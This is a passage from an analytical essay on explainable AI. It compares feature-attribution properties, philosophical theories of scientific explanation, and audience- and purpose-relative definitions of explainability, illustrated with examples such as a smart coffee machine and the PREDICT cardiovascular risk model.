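The guarantee also covers combinations of values that never occur, which can make an abductive explanation longer than necessary. Yu and colleagues shorten it by adding background knowledge. If every husband in the data is married, an explanation that lists "husband" doesn't also need to list marital status. In the adding example, without background knowledge, the explanation for X₁ = 4 and X₂ = −3 needs both features, because X₂ could be −4 and the sum would be 0. Among the combinations that can occur, however, X₁ = 4 always means a positive class, so with background knowledge X₁ alone is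 enough. This knowledge doesn't help with X₁ = −2, which occurs with both classes.

An auditor who needs to be certain when a prediction will hold may prefer this definition. But a list of features doesn't show how much each feature contributed or in which direction. Someone who sees X₁ on the list could easily think that its value of −2 counted in favour of the positive class, when it counted against it.

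### Association with the target

The *statistical association property*, which Haufe and colleagues take from earlier work by members of the same group, is a condition on feature attribution methods. A method has the property if

$$e_j\ \text{indicates importance}\ \Rightarrow\ X_j\not\perp Y$$

where *e*ⱼ is the method's score for feature *j* and the symbol on the right means "is not statistically independent of". A method may call a feature important only if the feature, taken alone, is associated with the target. This rules out X₂. It permits a method to call X₁ important but doesn't say how important X₁ is.

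Haufe and colleagues report that both versions of SHAP, LIME, counterfactuals and several other popular methods lack the property. They argue that most uses of XAI require it, including scientific discovery and checking a model against medical knowledge. Suppose a hiring model puts weight on an applicant's sex. The model may be using sex to predict performance at work, or it may be removing the effect of sex from some other feature. The two cases would call for very different responses from a regulator, but an importance score cannot distinguish between them.

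The usual tests of faithfulness don't help here. Many remove a feature and check whether the model's performance drops. Without X₂, the best possible accuracy in the adding example falls from 100% to 61%, so a method that rates X₂ as important passes the test. Haufe and colleagues see this as a flaw in the tests. One could also say that the tests correctly measure something else, the model's dependence on X₂.

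For the same reason, the association property would mislead an engineer who took "not important" to mean "safe to remove". Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who wants to discard unused features needs to know which ones the model uses.

A more serious difficulty with the association property is that it excludes features that matter only in combination. Suppose two independent features are each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the target is their product. Neither feature alone is associated with the target, but together they determine it. A method that satisfies the property can't identify either feature as important. Martin and Haufe make this point with a similar example, but they use the values 0 and 1, for which it doesn't quite work because a 0 in either feature already makes the product 0. The difficulty weakens the claim that scientific discovery always requires the property,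 since one of the discoveries Haufe and colleagues hope for is that of a disease caused by a complex interaction of unknown genetic factors.

Martin and Haufe try to allow for combinations without giving credit to suppressors. Their variant of Shapley values estimates what would happen if someone set the other features to given values, instead of just observing those values. In the adding example, it gives X₁ a score of 0.5 and X₂ a score of 0. The scores no longer add up to the output of 1, so an engineer who wants them to account for the whole output would need a different method. The method also requires knowing which variables cause which, and people rarely know this for real data.

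Researchers don't know how often suppressors distort explanations in practice. Haufe and colleagues say that suppressors are widespread in real datasets. However, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), which tested many methods on artificial data, says their effect is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between fields.

### Whether a more general theory would choose

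All the answers in the table are true of the same model, so they don't contradict each other, and a sufficiently general theory could include them all. It is less clear whether that theory could also be used to choose which answer to give.

In *A Formal Approach to Explainability*, Wolf, Galanti and Hazan (2019) offer an early theory of this kind, which treats an explanation as the result of a function that combines the model's input and output. One criterion, validity, requires that the output can be recovered from the explanation. Both pairs of Shapley scores pass because each pair adds up to the output. The counterfactual passes because a positive case needs lower values and a negative case needs higher ones. The abductive explanation passes if it includes the feature values. Only the association property's verdict fails, because it is the same for every case. Validity therefore leaves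 four answers to choose from. Wolf and colleagues also hope that people will understand the explanations, but they say this cannot be formalised.

The 2023 proposal by Barbiero and colleagues is more ambitious. It uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies processes and how they combine, to describe how a model learns and produces explanations. It defines an explanation as a set of sentences in a formal language, or as an interpretation that gives those sentences concrete meaning. One of their examples is a sentence meaning that anything that flies and is not an animal is a plane.

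The paper says this definition covers earlier ones, including Miller's answer to a why-question and the definition in the XAI Handbook. The definition is also useful for comparing explanations. For example, a heatmap and a LIME bar chart that cover the same number of features can express the same things and differ only in presentation.

All the answers in the table qualify because they can be written as sentences in a formal language, including both "X₂ contributed +3" and "X₂ contributed 0.5". The definition doesn't require the sentences to be true of the model, so "X₂ contributed 100" would qualify too. This leaves the choice between answers open, though a defender could say that Barbiero and colleagues had a different but reasonable aim, which was to provide a common notation and a better way to classify methods. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024), another framework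 based on category theory, is mainly a way to compare models and analyse how interpretable each of their components is, and the only component in the adding example is an addition that everyone already understands.

Some of the same researchers later argued, in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025), that existing definitions of interpretability don't help anyone design an interpretable model. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) adds that earlier work, including frameworks based on category theory, offers no formal way to test whether a model is interpretable. It proposes four conditions. A user must be able to predict the model's outputs, the model must keep only the information it needs for the task, its variables must mean what they mean to the user, and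 its structure must be of a kind the user can reason about. The paper hypothesizes, but does not prove, that these conditions are enough.

This theory disqualifies ordinary feature attribution, which works with the original inputs and doesn't guarantee a more compact summary that keeps everything relevant to the output. In the adding example, the sum X₁ + X₂ is such a summary, with only two possible values compared with 18 possible combinations of inputs. By this standard, a user should look at the sum and ignore the separate scores. X₂ is still needed to calculate the sum, so it counts as relevant under this theory even though the association property rules it out.

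The theory gives no reason to prefer either counterfactual or abductive explanations. It also takes the user as given. In one of the paper's examples, a model is interpretable to a researcher but not to a student who can reason only about linear relationships. Barbiero and colleagues use this dependence on the user to answer the objection that no universal definition is possible. Three of their four conditions refer explicitly to a human user, so the same definition can give different results for different users.

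Other recent theories also make the answer depend on people. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) says an explanation's quality depends on the goals and abilities of whoever interprets it. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) defines an explanation as a representation of a model in a given language, for a given audience and purpose. It calls a model explainable if some representation is accurate, understandable to that audience and sufficient for that purpose. Under this definition, −2 and +3 could be the right answer for the engineer and the wrong one for the doctor, but someone must first state what each of them needs.

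## The argument against a single definition

Gomes and colleagues argue against a single definition in one short paragraph. They accept that existing definitions have some merit, but object that these are too general and that researchers have not agreed on any of them. They would instead list design goals for each application, which are the results each audience needs an explanation to achieve.

Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

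1. What an explanation has to do varies with the domain and the audience.
2. A definition broad enough to cover every case is too general to yield requirements.
3. A definition specific enough to yield requirements leaves out legitimate explanations.
4. No definition commands a consensus.
5. Developers should therefore set requirements separately for each application.

Gomes and colleagues' argument needs the premise that a specific definition would leave out legitimate explanations, but they never state it. Without it, someone could answer their complaint by writing a more detailed definition. They give the rest of the argument in their survey, although they say only that the definitions they have seen are too general, not that every broad definition must be. They also assume, without saying so, that a definition of explanation should yield requirements for the people who build AI systems.

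### Different needs and different definitions

The four audiences of the cancer detector each needed a different explanation, and needs also vary between industries. Gomes and colleagues point out that the driver of a self-driving car may need an explanation before the car turns, in time to take the wheel. After an accident, the authorities need a log of what the car did and why. For manufacturing tasks that have no good alternative to AI, a minimal explanation is usually enough to persuade a company to adopt it.

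In *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) imagine a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. A developer may want to know how the car interpreted its inputs. The passenger may need to know that the car swerved to save a life, and a court may want to know which rules led to the decision and who is responsible for the damage. According to Gilpin and colleagues, an explanation that serves one of them is useless to the others. This is an exaggeration, since a court might well want to know whether the car misread its camera images, but the three clearly want different information.

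Different audiences also ask different questions, which weakens the case against a single definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* notes that people's interests determine what they want explained. One audience may ask why light knocks electrons out of a metal, and another why the sun bends starlight, but answering both doesn't require two definitions of explanation. Differences between audiences would count against a single definition only if what counted as an explanation still depended on the audience once the question was completely fixed.

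*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) offers a possible case. A small boy asks a biomedical researcher why his older brother has Down's syndrome, but the boy cannot understand the answer. Non-pragmatic theories define an explanation as the correct answer to a why-question, so by that definition the researcher has explained the syndrome. Pragmatic theories define it as a good answer for a particular audience, so the researcher has not explained it to the boy. The example therefore persuades only people who already favour a pragmatic theory, because others will say that the explanation is the same for everyone and that some people can't follow it. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) takes the pragmatic side and concludes that no single answer from an automated system is certain to explain a decision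 to everyone.

*Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* gives a reason for variation that doesn't depend on what audiences want. Engineers who invent explanation methods build in assumptions about what explanations exist and how people can come to know them. These assumptions affect whether a method's explanations are valid in a given domain.

### A definition with strict conditions

The best-known strict definition of explanation comes from the philosophy of science. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) begins with a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then rises fast. The glass tube warms first and expands, leaving more room for the mercury, so its level drops. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does. The explanation combines particular facts, such as that the tube is made of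 glass, with general laws about how materials expand and conduct heat. Together, these facts and laws entail that the mercury will drop and then rise.

Hempel and Oppenheim turn this into a general pattern, which philosophers now call the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"):

$$\frac{C_1,\ldots,C_k\qquad L_1,\ldots,L_r}{E}$$

The *C* statements describe particular conditions, the *L* statements are general laws, and *E* describes what happened. An explanation must meet four conditions:

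- *E* follows logically from the statements above the line.
- The derivation needs at least one general law.
- Experiment or observation could test the statements above the line, at least in principle.
- Those statements are true.

An explanation of this kind could also have served as a prediction if it had been available in time. The definition does yield requirements, because a reader can check a proposed explanation against each condition.

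Unfortunately, some arguments meet all four conditions and explain nothing. Suppose a flagpole of height *h* stands in sunlight with the sun at an angle θ above the horizon. The length of its shadow is

$$s=\frac{h}{\tan\theta}$$

Anyone who knows a pole's height and the sun's angle can derive the length of the pole's shadow, and the derivation explains why the shadow is that long. The same laws of light can be used to derive the height from the shadow and the angle, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Similarly, anyone could calculate the day's temperature from the bicycle-hire regression's prediction and all the other inputs, but the prediction doesn't explain why the day had that temperature.

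The model also seems to exclude some ordinary explanations. The philosopher Michael Scriven gave the example of an inkwell that tips over because someone's knee hit the desk. People accept this explanation although it mentions no law. Hempel replied that anyone who says the knee "caused" the inkwell to tip over is tacitly claiming that some law connects the two events. Hempel and Oppenheim had already said in the 1948 paper that a burst tyre is only an incomplete explanation of a car crash.

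The flagpole example refutes the model by showing that it counts too much as explanation, but the argument against a single definition needs evidence that specific definitions leave out too much. The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought the model was missing causation, since the pole causes the shadow and not the other way around. If he was right, a better definition would fix the problem.

Salmon's own first replacement is more useful evidence. It explains an outcome by dividing a population into groups until no further division would change the probability of that outcome. For quick recovery from a strep infection, one group might be patients who took penicillin and have a strain that responds to it, and the other might be all the remaining patients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that researchers may be able to meet this requirement for some quantum phenomena but not in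 economics or sociology, where another relevant division is almost always possible. Definitions that require laws have a similar problem in biology, where many scientists and philosophers think there are few laws.

In these cases, requirements precise enough to check exclude whole disciplines. The cases support the step that Gomes and colleagues leave unstated, though a few failed definitions can't show that every specific definition will fail.

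### A definition that lets in almost anything

Bas van Fraassen's theory, from his 1980 book *The Scientific Image*, is much less strict. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and a why-question has three parts:

$$Q=\langle P_k,\,X,\,R\rangle$$

*P*ₖ is what happened, and *X* is the contrast class, the set of things that might have happened instead. *R* is the relevance relation, the kind of connection the questioner wants to know about. Someone who asks why an electrical conductor is warped may mean "when that other one is straight" or "when it used to be straight", which are different contrasts. The relevance relation can also differ, because the questioner may want to know what bent the conductor or what purpose its shape serves in a power station.

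A refused loan applicant can ask "Why did the bank refuse me and not my neighbour?" or "Why did it refuse me this year and not last year?" Both questions are about the same decision by the same model, but their answers may have nothing in common.

A good answer has to be true, favour what happened over the alternatives, and do better than rival answers. Beyond that, context decides whether an answer is good. Van Fraassen tells a story in which someone builds a tower to a particular height so that its shadow will be a particular length. In this context, the shadow seems to explain the height. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon reply in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987) that the builder's desire for such a shadow, rather than the shadow itself, explains the height.

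Their main objection is that the theory puts no restrictions on *R*. Someone could define a relation of "astral influence" between the time of a person's death and the positions of the stars and planets at that moment. Under the theory, those positions would then explain the death. For any two true statements, some relation will make one relevant to the other, so the theory allows almost any truth to explain any other.

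Van Fraassen can answer that current science doesn't recognise astral influence. Kitcher and Salmon think this answer would conflict with his own view. If there are objective limits on what can explain what, a theory can have an objective merit beyond fitting what people observe, which van Fraassen denies. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, defends him, arguing that the two critics misunderstand the role of context in his theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds van Fraassen's answer plausible as far as it goes, but notes that it gives little help to scientists who agree that a theory is true and disagree about whether it explains something.

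XAI researchers are often in this position. They can agree on every number in a model and still dispute whether feature scores, similar training examples or internal mechanisms explain its output. They could use van Fraassen's theory to see that they disagree about *R*, but they have no accepted practice for settling which *R* to use.

Adding a purpose to the definition may not restrict it enough. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* asks why a developer shouldn't offer oncologists a hypnotising explanation if the only aim is to make more of them trust an AI's diagnoses.

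A definition can be too broad to be useful, but some broad definitions are useful. Gomes and colleagues say that no general definition works for every task in every domain, but they call one by Arrieta and co-authors (2019) the most satisfactory they have seen. Under that definition, an explainable AI is one that, given an audience, "produces details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand". Gomes and colleagues use this definition to identify factors that should shape any explanation, including the audience and faithfulness.

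If faithfulness is a requirement for every audience, a general definition is more informative than they allow in their later paragraph. Their suggestion for patients, comparing labelled X-rays, fits this requirement poorly. Arrieta's definition also leaves the audience to be specified for each use, and a definition of this kind may avoid being either too general or too specific.

*How to Reconcile a Unified Account of Explanation with Explanatory Diversity* (Rice and Rohwer, 2021) begins with a dilemma for *explanatory pluralism*, the view that there are many kinds of explanation. Either nothing unites the kinds, and it is unclear why they all count as explanations, or something does, and pluralism seems to be false. Rice and Rohwer answer that explanation is a cluster concept. Several different combinations of features are each enough to make something an explanation, but no single feature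 is necessary for all explanations. A cluster definition could be quite specific and still include causal, mechanistic and statistical explanations, but a developer couldn't tell from it which combination a cancer patient needs.

### How far the other critics go

*Social Construction of XAI* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2022) concludes only that a single definition is neither feasible nor desirable "at this stage" of the field. It draws on a sociological theory about how groups shape technologies, and its main example is the bicycle. Riders, their families and mechanics had different ideas of what a bicycle should be. The first bicycles had no brakes because the young men who rode them wanted the thrill. The penny-farthing had a huge front wheel and a small back one, and many other bicycles had handlebars that didn't turn. Over about 200 years, some of these ideas lasted and others disappeared, a process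 the theory calls closure.

Ehsan and Riedl see similar groups in XAI. Language researchers often explain an answer with text that justifies it, while vision researchers use heatmaps. They argue that if the field had settled on one meaning too early, newer work, such as research on explanations for people outside AI, would have had no room to develop.

The bicycle is a better precedent for leaving designs open than for leaving a word undefined. A loose definition, such as a two-wheeled vehicle propelled by its rider, would have covered both the penny-farthing and the mountain bike without stopping anyone from inventing either. Ehsan and Riedl nearly give such a definition of XAI when they report a general consensus that it should make an AI system's functioning or decisions easy for people to understand. They also deny that anything goes, and want researchers to state precisely in each paper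 what they mean by explainability and how that serves the field's shared goals.

Gilpin and colleagues are mainly concerned with ambiguity. They call "explanation" a suitcase word, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's term for a word that holds several meanings. Researchers move between a technical sense and the everyday one, and so build systems whose outputs fit a technical definition but don't help the intended audience. Asking people whether they are satisfied with an explanation is not a good safeguard, because the psychologist Ellen Langer and her co-authors found in 1978 that people will accept empty information if it has the grammatical form of an explanation. Gilpin and colleagues would judge an explanation by its use, by what its audience knows, and by what the system can reveal about its own reasoning. They regard the lack of a common definition as part of the problem and don't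 argue that one is impossible.

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, makes a stronger claim, that there are different types of explanation and that none can replace the others. Yao distinguishes four:

| Type | What it is for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Finding the mechanisms behind a particular output | Heatmaps, LIME, Shapley values |
| Expectation | Knowing how the model behaves in general | Readable models, guarantees of robustness |
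| Explication | Making an output understandable to a person | Interface design, "what-if" tools |
| Role | Judging whether the model is suitable for its job | Regulation, human review |

Yao compares these types with the questions people might ask about a wrong prescription. Learning that a doctor wrote it helps people who want to know whether the writer was allowed to prescribe medicine, but not those who want to know how the mistake happened. Most current XAI methods are diagnostic, and Yao would call them "AI model diagnostics" so that people don't mistake them for complete explanations. Similarly, an aeroplane's flight recorder is only the start of a crash investigation, which must also examine the crew, the maintenance and the regulations.

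However, a single idea underlies all four types. Yao borrows a theory in which one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second or its probability. In Yao's account, an explanation identifies something that people could change to get the result they want. This is close to a general definition of explanation, with the four types under it. It works least well for explication, where the desired result is the reader's understanding, which the explanation itself produces.

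*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* goes further than Yao by dropping a condition from an earlier form of pluralism, which allowed an event to have several explanations only if someone could say how they were related. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) is more moderate. It accepts that different problems call for different explanations and supports separate benchmarks for each domain, but it also proposes that all explanations, and the methods that produce them, should be robust.

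### What disagreement proves

The lack of a consensus doesn't show that there is no correct definition. Shaheen (2017) argues in *Explanatory Pluralism and Philosophy of Language* that a counterexample like the flagpole refutes one general theory, but philosophers may not have found the right one yet. Rival definitions also aren't evidence that explanation is several things, because everyday concepts are often vague and philosophers can make the same vague concept precise in different ways.

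In 1944, the logician Alfred Tarski thought that several concepts share the word "true", and that people should give each concept its own name and study it separately. Yao's four terms reflect a similar approach. If Tarski's approach is right for explanation, the search for a single definition is a mistake, rather than merely unfinished, as it would be if Shaheen's were right.

Shaheen's own account shows how little a single definition might contain. On this account, people use the same vocabulary, such as "because", to express the same general concepts in all explanations. Some pluralists object that concepts this general are empty. Shaheen replies that "because" at least has a direction, so if the pole's height explains the shadow, the shadow can't explain the height. In a footnote, Shaheen concedes that there are two sets of concepts, one causal and one only metaphorically causal. Even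 if the account is correct, it would give the developers of a cancer detector very little guidance.

Gomes and colleagues can reply that they don't need to prove that no definition exists, because developers can't wait for philosophers to agree and can write down what oncologists and patients need in the meantime. Ehsan and Riedl similarly observe that AI research has come this far without agreeing on what "intelligence" means. The lack of consensus is a good reason not to wait for agreement, but it isn't much of a reason to prefer a list of goals, because developers could also choose a reasonable working definition and carry on.

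### Whether a definition must supply requirements

A dictionary can define "bridge" without giving the load a particular bridge must carry. Engineers work that out from the site and the traffic, and nobody concludes from this that "bridge" has no single definition. Likewise, a definition of explanation could be correct even if nobody could tell from it what to show a patient.

Philosophers of science have had a similar dispute. Weber, De Vreese and Van Bouwel write in *How to Study Scientific Explanation?* that Hempel, Kitcher and Salmon succeeded in replacing the vague everyday idea of explanation with precise ones, but gave no arguments for their claims about how scientists explain things and how they should. Shaheen, responding to a 2013 book by Weber and co-authors, says Hempel wasn't committed to such claims. Hempel explicitly said that his models did not describe how working scientists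 formulate their explanations. On Shaheen's reading, a definition can succeed without giving scientists any instructions.

Gomes and colleagues can fairly reply to this objection that they are judging definitions by their use in building systems. They propose a discipline of "explanation engineering", modelled on requirements engineering, the part of software development that works out what a system has to do. A definition that contains no requirements isn't enough for this purpose, but that doesn't show that developers would do as well without one.

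Developers also need a rough idea of what an explanation is before they can decide which goals belong on the list. One goal that Gomes and colleagues suggest for end users is protection from the system's mistakes, which an automatic brake could provide in a car without explaining anything. Gomes and colleagues have their own idea of what an explanation is. Elsewhere in the survey, they describe explanation as putting observations of a model into "a more digestible format".

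### Comparing results without shared terms

Palacio and colleagues worried that nobody can compare two methods that explain in different senses of the word. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, similarly writes that it is hard to judge whether methods for making AI less opaque succeed, because people don't agree on what "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" mean. Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, complain that researchers usually support a new method with ad hoc or subjective measures, which makes meaningful comparison very hard. They think measuring explainability first requires a thorough definition of explanation.

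One measure of explainability is based on the philosopher Peter Achinstein's definition of explaining as answering questions with the intention of producing understanding. Software uses language models to estimate how well a text answers basic questions, such as why, how, who and what if, about each important aspect of a subject. The average is the text's "degree of explainability". Experiments and user studies with more than 190 participants, on two AI systems, one for health care and one for finance, supported the measure.

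The score makes texts comparable, but only for people who accept the definition behind it. Sovrano and Vitali list five philosophical definitions of explanation and base the score on one. They also believe a false explanation can still be a good one, so they treat truth as a separate matter. A text that answered every question falsely could therefore score well, which would make the score a poor guide for an accident investigator.

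Gilpin and colleagues suggest comparing explanations without a single score, by giving each one a "nutrition label" that states its purpose and rates its interpretability, accuracy, elaborateness (how much detail it gives) and faithfulness. Developers and regulators would look for high faithfulness, and people who work with the system for medium. Low faithfulness would be enough for people affected by a decision, because the explanation is meant to give them confidence. This last recommendation is hard to reconcile with their warning about systems that people trust without good reason.

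Even with the label, researchers would need shared terms, because they would have to agree on how to measure faithfulness and the other three qualities. But this is a smaller task than agreeing on what an explanation is. Researchers can compare two heatmap methods meant to help radiologists notice a model's errors by how well they do that, even if the methods' inventors define explanation differently. Comparing a method that helps loan applicants contest a refusal with one that helps engineers find a bug is harder, and a single definition would help only if it came with a measure that suited both.

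## Definitions that name an audience and a purpose

A single definition can treat different cases differently. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs in amounts that are harmless to people, but vets and doctors can share one definition of "poison" if it leaves blanks for the species and the dose. A definition of explanation could likewise leave blanks for the audience, the purpose and whatever else differs between cases. This is the best reply to Gomes and colleagues, because such a definition is general but becomes specific once someone fills in the blanks.

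### How researchers added the variables

Arrieta and co-authors, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, started from a dictionary entry that defines an explanation as details or reasons that make something clear. They added "given a certain audience" because the audience affects which details are worth giving and whether those details make anything clear. They also criticised an earlier definition for mentioning understanding and trust but not other purposes, such as checking fairness. Their own definition does not specify a purpose, although they remark that it implicitly assumes one.

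In *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, Bohlender and Köhl (2019) define explanation relative to a target group. A representation of some information explains something to the group if processing it makes any representative member understand that thing. Their example is a car navigation system that sends the driver off the motorway and back on at the next junction, after receiving a message about an accident on the stretch in between. An engineer could find this in the message log, but the log is too long and technical for most drivers, who would do better with a symbol on the map. Because the definition only requires representative members to understand, one driver who can't read maps doesn't disqualify the symbol.

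Bohlender and Köhl planned to add context to the definition, since people may understand a complicated explanation only if they have enough time. *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Köhl, Baum and colleagues, 2019) added both context and an "aspect", because a person can understand a system in one respect and not in another.

Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, collected 229 papers and discussed the definitions in them with six philosophers and psychologists. They concluded that explainability has several complementary definitions, and then wrote an abstract definition that each project can adjust. Under this definition, a system is explainable if someone or something can give an addressee information that enables them to understand a certain aspect of the system in a certain context. These aspects include the system's reasoning, internal parameters,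 intentions and performance.

In a 2023 thesis, Chazette weakened "enables" to "contributes to" in the definition, as Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) report in *In Terms of Explainability*. With this wording, one answer in a longer conversation can count as an explanation. In 2024, Schwammberger and two co-authors added to the definition a goal that the explanation is supposed to serve.

### The coffee machine

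Leue and colleagues combine these versions. They define an explanation as information that helps a representative of a target group understand an explanandum (the thing being explained) in a particular context and with a particular goal.

In one example, Bob tries several times to order a coffee from a smart machine, then gives up. Later, his smart-home app tells him that the order failed because cleaning was still in progress. Bob represents the target group of consumers, the explanandum is the failed order, and the goal might be to keep his trust. A maintenance worker who wants to know why cleaning takes so long belongs to a different target group and would learn little from this message.

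Leue and colleagues also separate the system that explains from the system it explains, and give each its own context. Bob's order failed while he was at the machine, and the explanation reached his phone later. If the machine had shown the message on its own screen during his first attempt, it would have been what they call self-explainable, and Bob would have known to wait.

The definition requires the information to contribute to understanding, but not to achieve the goal. If the goal was to get Bob a coffee, the message came too late to achieve it but still counts as an explanation.

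Leue and colleagues then set out requirements for explanations and apply them to two imagined scenarios at a city junction. In one, the driver of an emergency vehicle can't see the junction clearly and asks the traffic-management system for a quick and safe way through. They use the driver's need for a correct answer to justify a stricter definition, in which the information must be "provably correct" and must "measurably" contribute to understanding.

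The scenario shows that correctness matters to this driver, but it leaves open whether incorrect information can ever explain anything. Leue and colleagues concede that their new conditions are not necessary for explanations. They add the conditions because they consider explanations based on false information undesirable, which builds a standard of quality into the definition.

### Whether "provably correct" is too strict

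*From Explanation Correctness to Explanation Goodness* (Schwammberger, 2024) calls for engineers to derive correct explanations from a system's specification and for social scientists to work out how to fit them to each audience. Deriving explanations this way is feasible for a coffee machine. If its specification states that it refuses orders during cleaning, software can derive why a user's order failed.

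Showing that a model is correct is much harder when people are part of what needs explaining. Bersani, Camilli and colleagues (2023), in *A Conceptual Framework for Explainability Requirements in Software-Intensive Systems*, imagine a hospital where a nurse and a robot compete to reach the same medical kit. The robot has a 99% chance of winning, and the nurse wants to know why, to decide when to give up and do something more urgent. The explanation might mention their speeds and starting positions and the robot's battery. The scenario also includes how tired people are and how often they ignore instructions. Nobody could prove that a model of a tired nurse is correct. Leue and colleagues require correct models of both the system and its surroundings, though they admit that such models involve idealisations. Read strictly, this requirement would rule out an explanation that could help the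 nurse.

Bersani and colleagues have a more modest requirement:

$$Q_E(M)\geq\epsilon$$

Here *Q* is the quality of the explanations that a means *M* produces, and ε is a minimum that the audience chooses. The nurse might rate a sample of explanations from 1 to 5 and require an average above 4. This requirement is easy to check, but the ratings measure how much the nurse likes the explanations, and people sometimes accept explanations that have no content.

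How much "provably correct" rules out also depends on what "correct" means. *Correct Explanations and How to Define Them* (2025) divides correctness into soundness and completeness. In the usual sense of these words, a sound explanation contains nothing false and a complete one leaves out nothing relevant. Bob's message is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out why the machine was still cleaning. If provable correctness means only soundness, it allows simplifications that leave things out.

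It would still exclude simplifications that distort, such as LIME's simple model of the spam filter. A developer could avoid the distortion by reporting only how the filter responded to the altered copies. That report would be provably true, but it would not cover other comments.

The condition that an explanation must measurably help is easier to defend. Chazette and colleagues say that researchers can measure understanding with questionnaires and usability tests. Bohlender and Köhl warn against relying on effects alone, because an engineer who receives a ready-made fix can repair a bug without understanding it. Leue and colleagues say that a person understands something if they have "one or several" abilities, ranging from recognising content to designing something with it. If one ability is enough, Bob might pass just by recognising that the message is about cleaning.

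### A test for whole models

In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren give a definition with variables for the audience, the language and the purpose. They want regulators to be able to check whether a model is explainable, so they also propose a test of *inherent explainability*, which a model passes if people can explain the whole model from its own structure.

The test treats a model as a network of calculation steps. Someone divides the network into parts and annotates each part with a hypothesis about what it does and evidence for that hypothesis. The evidence can be a mathematical derivation or an experiment, such as removing the part and seeing what changes, as long as the audience accepts the method. Further annotations explain how the parts combine, until one at the top covers the whole model. The model passes if every part and every combination has a valid annotation.

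Merry and colleagues apply this to PREDICT, a model that New Zealand doctors use to estimate a patient's risk of heart attack, stroke and similar events over the next five years. Its developers used the records of 401,752 patients. For each sex, the risk is

$$\text{risk}=1-S_0^{\exp(\eta)}$$

*S*₀ is the probability that a reference patient will have no such event in five years, which is 0.9832 for women and 0.9748 for men. The reference patient has average age, blood pressure and cholesterol, and a standard value for everything else. For this patient η is 0, and each of 12 predictors can raise or lower it.

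A woman with all the reference values has a risk of about 1.7%. Smoking multiplies the exponent by 1.86, which raises her risk to 3.1%. If she also has diabetes, the exponent rises by another factor of 1.72, and her risk is 5.3%.

Merry and colleagues write 12 annotations for the predictors, four for groups of predictors and one for the whole model. The model gives women who take blood-pressure medication a higher predicted risk, with a factor of 1.40. The annotation for this predictor explains that doctors prescribe the medication to people who are already at higher risk, so the factor doesn't mean that the medication is harmful. This explanation is useful, but it is a claim about doctors and patients, and the annotation's only evidence is the model's coefficients, which can't establish it.

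Another annotation contains a mistake. Its hypothesis is that former smokers have a 15–25% higher risk than people who never smoked, but the figures given as evidence are 9% for women and 8% for men. Since the test requires every annotation to be valid, the published explanation fails until someone corrects this line. Merry and colleagues drafted the annotations with an AI tool and checked them by hand, so the mistake suggests that this checking is less reliable than they hoped. The mistake also counts in favour of their format, because any reader can find it by comparing the claim with the evidence below it.

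The test has a more basic weakness, which Merry and colleagues partly acknowledge. Suppose a linear regression has 10,000 features, each with a simple annotation, and one more annotation states that all the contributions add up. This meets the formal conditions but would help hardly anyone understand the model. Merry and colleagues conclude that it would probably fail because of the audience, so the formal test doesn't decide this case. They are also inconsistent about what passing means. They describe the test as sufficient but not necessary, yet define an inherently explainable model as one that meets its conditions. By that definition the large regression is inherently explainable, but they later say that very large regressions are not.

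They expect most dense neural networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, to fail because these networks have no natural parts. Even a small one with 336 connections has about 10¹⁰¹ possible sets of connections to consider. But a search can still succeed without trying every combination. Anthropic's researchers found Claude's intermediate step about Texas this way, although they explained only a fraction of the computation.

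### What the definitions exclude before anyone fills them in

A definition that leaves the audience or purpose open would be of little use if it excluded nothing until someone specified them. The definition by Arrieta and colleagues comes close to this, because nearly any output is clear to some audience and the definition doesn't require the details or reasons to be true.

Bohlender and Köhl exclude more, starting with any message its audience can't process, such as a navigation system's spoken explanation to a deaf driver. They also require more than a feeling of understanding, which rules out the hypnotising explanation for oncologists, even if the purpose is to make them trust the model. Finally, they require a faithful explanation to carry real information about the explanandum, which a made-up story doesn't.

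Merry and colleagues' definition excludes the most. They don't count feature scores or heatmaps as explanations by themselves, because a score is not a claim about how the model behaves and can only be evidence for one. Their definition also seems to exclude explanations of single predictions, because it requires the thing explained to be a model. A counterfactual explanation of a refused loan, for example, is not a representation of the bank's model. A definition with variables can therefore still be too narrow if it has no variable for what is being explained.

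The fixed parts of a definition can also help researchers sort a literature. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) reviews 105 studies. Only 56 of them define explainability, even implicitly. The review defines self-explainability as the ability to produce explanations of behaviour at runtime, and leaves open how many features, reasons or steps an explanation contains. Only 24 of the studies are about self-explainability in this sense.

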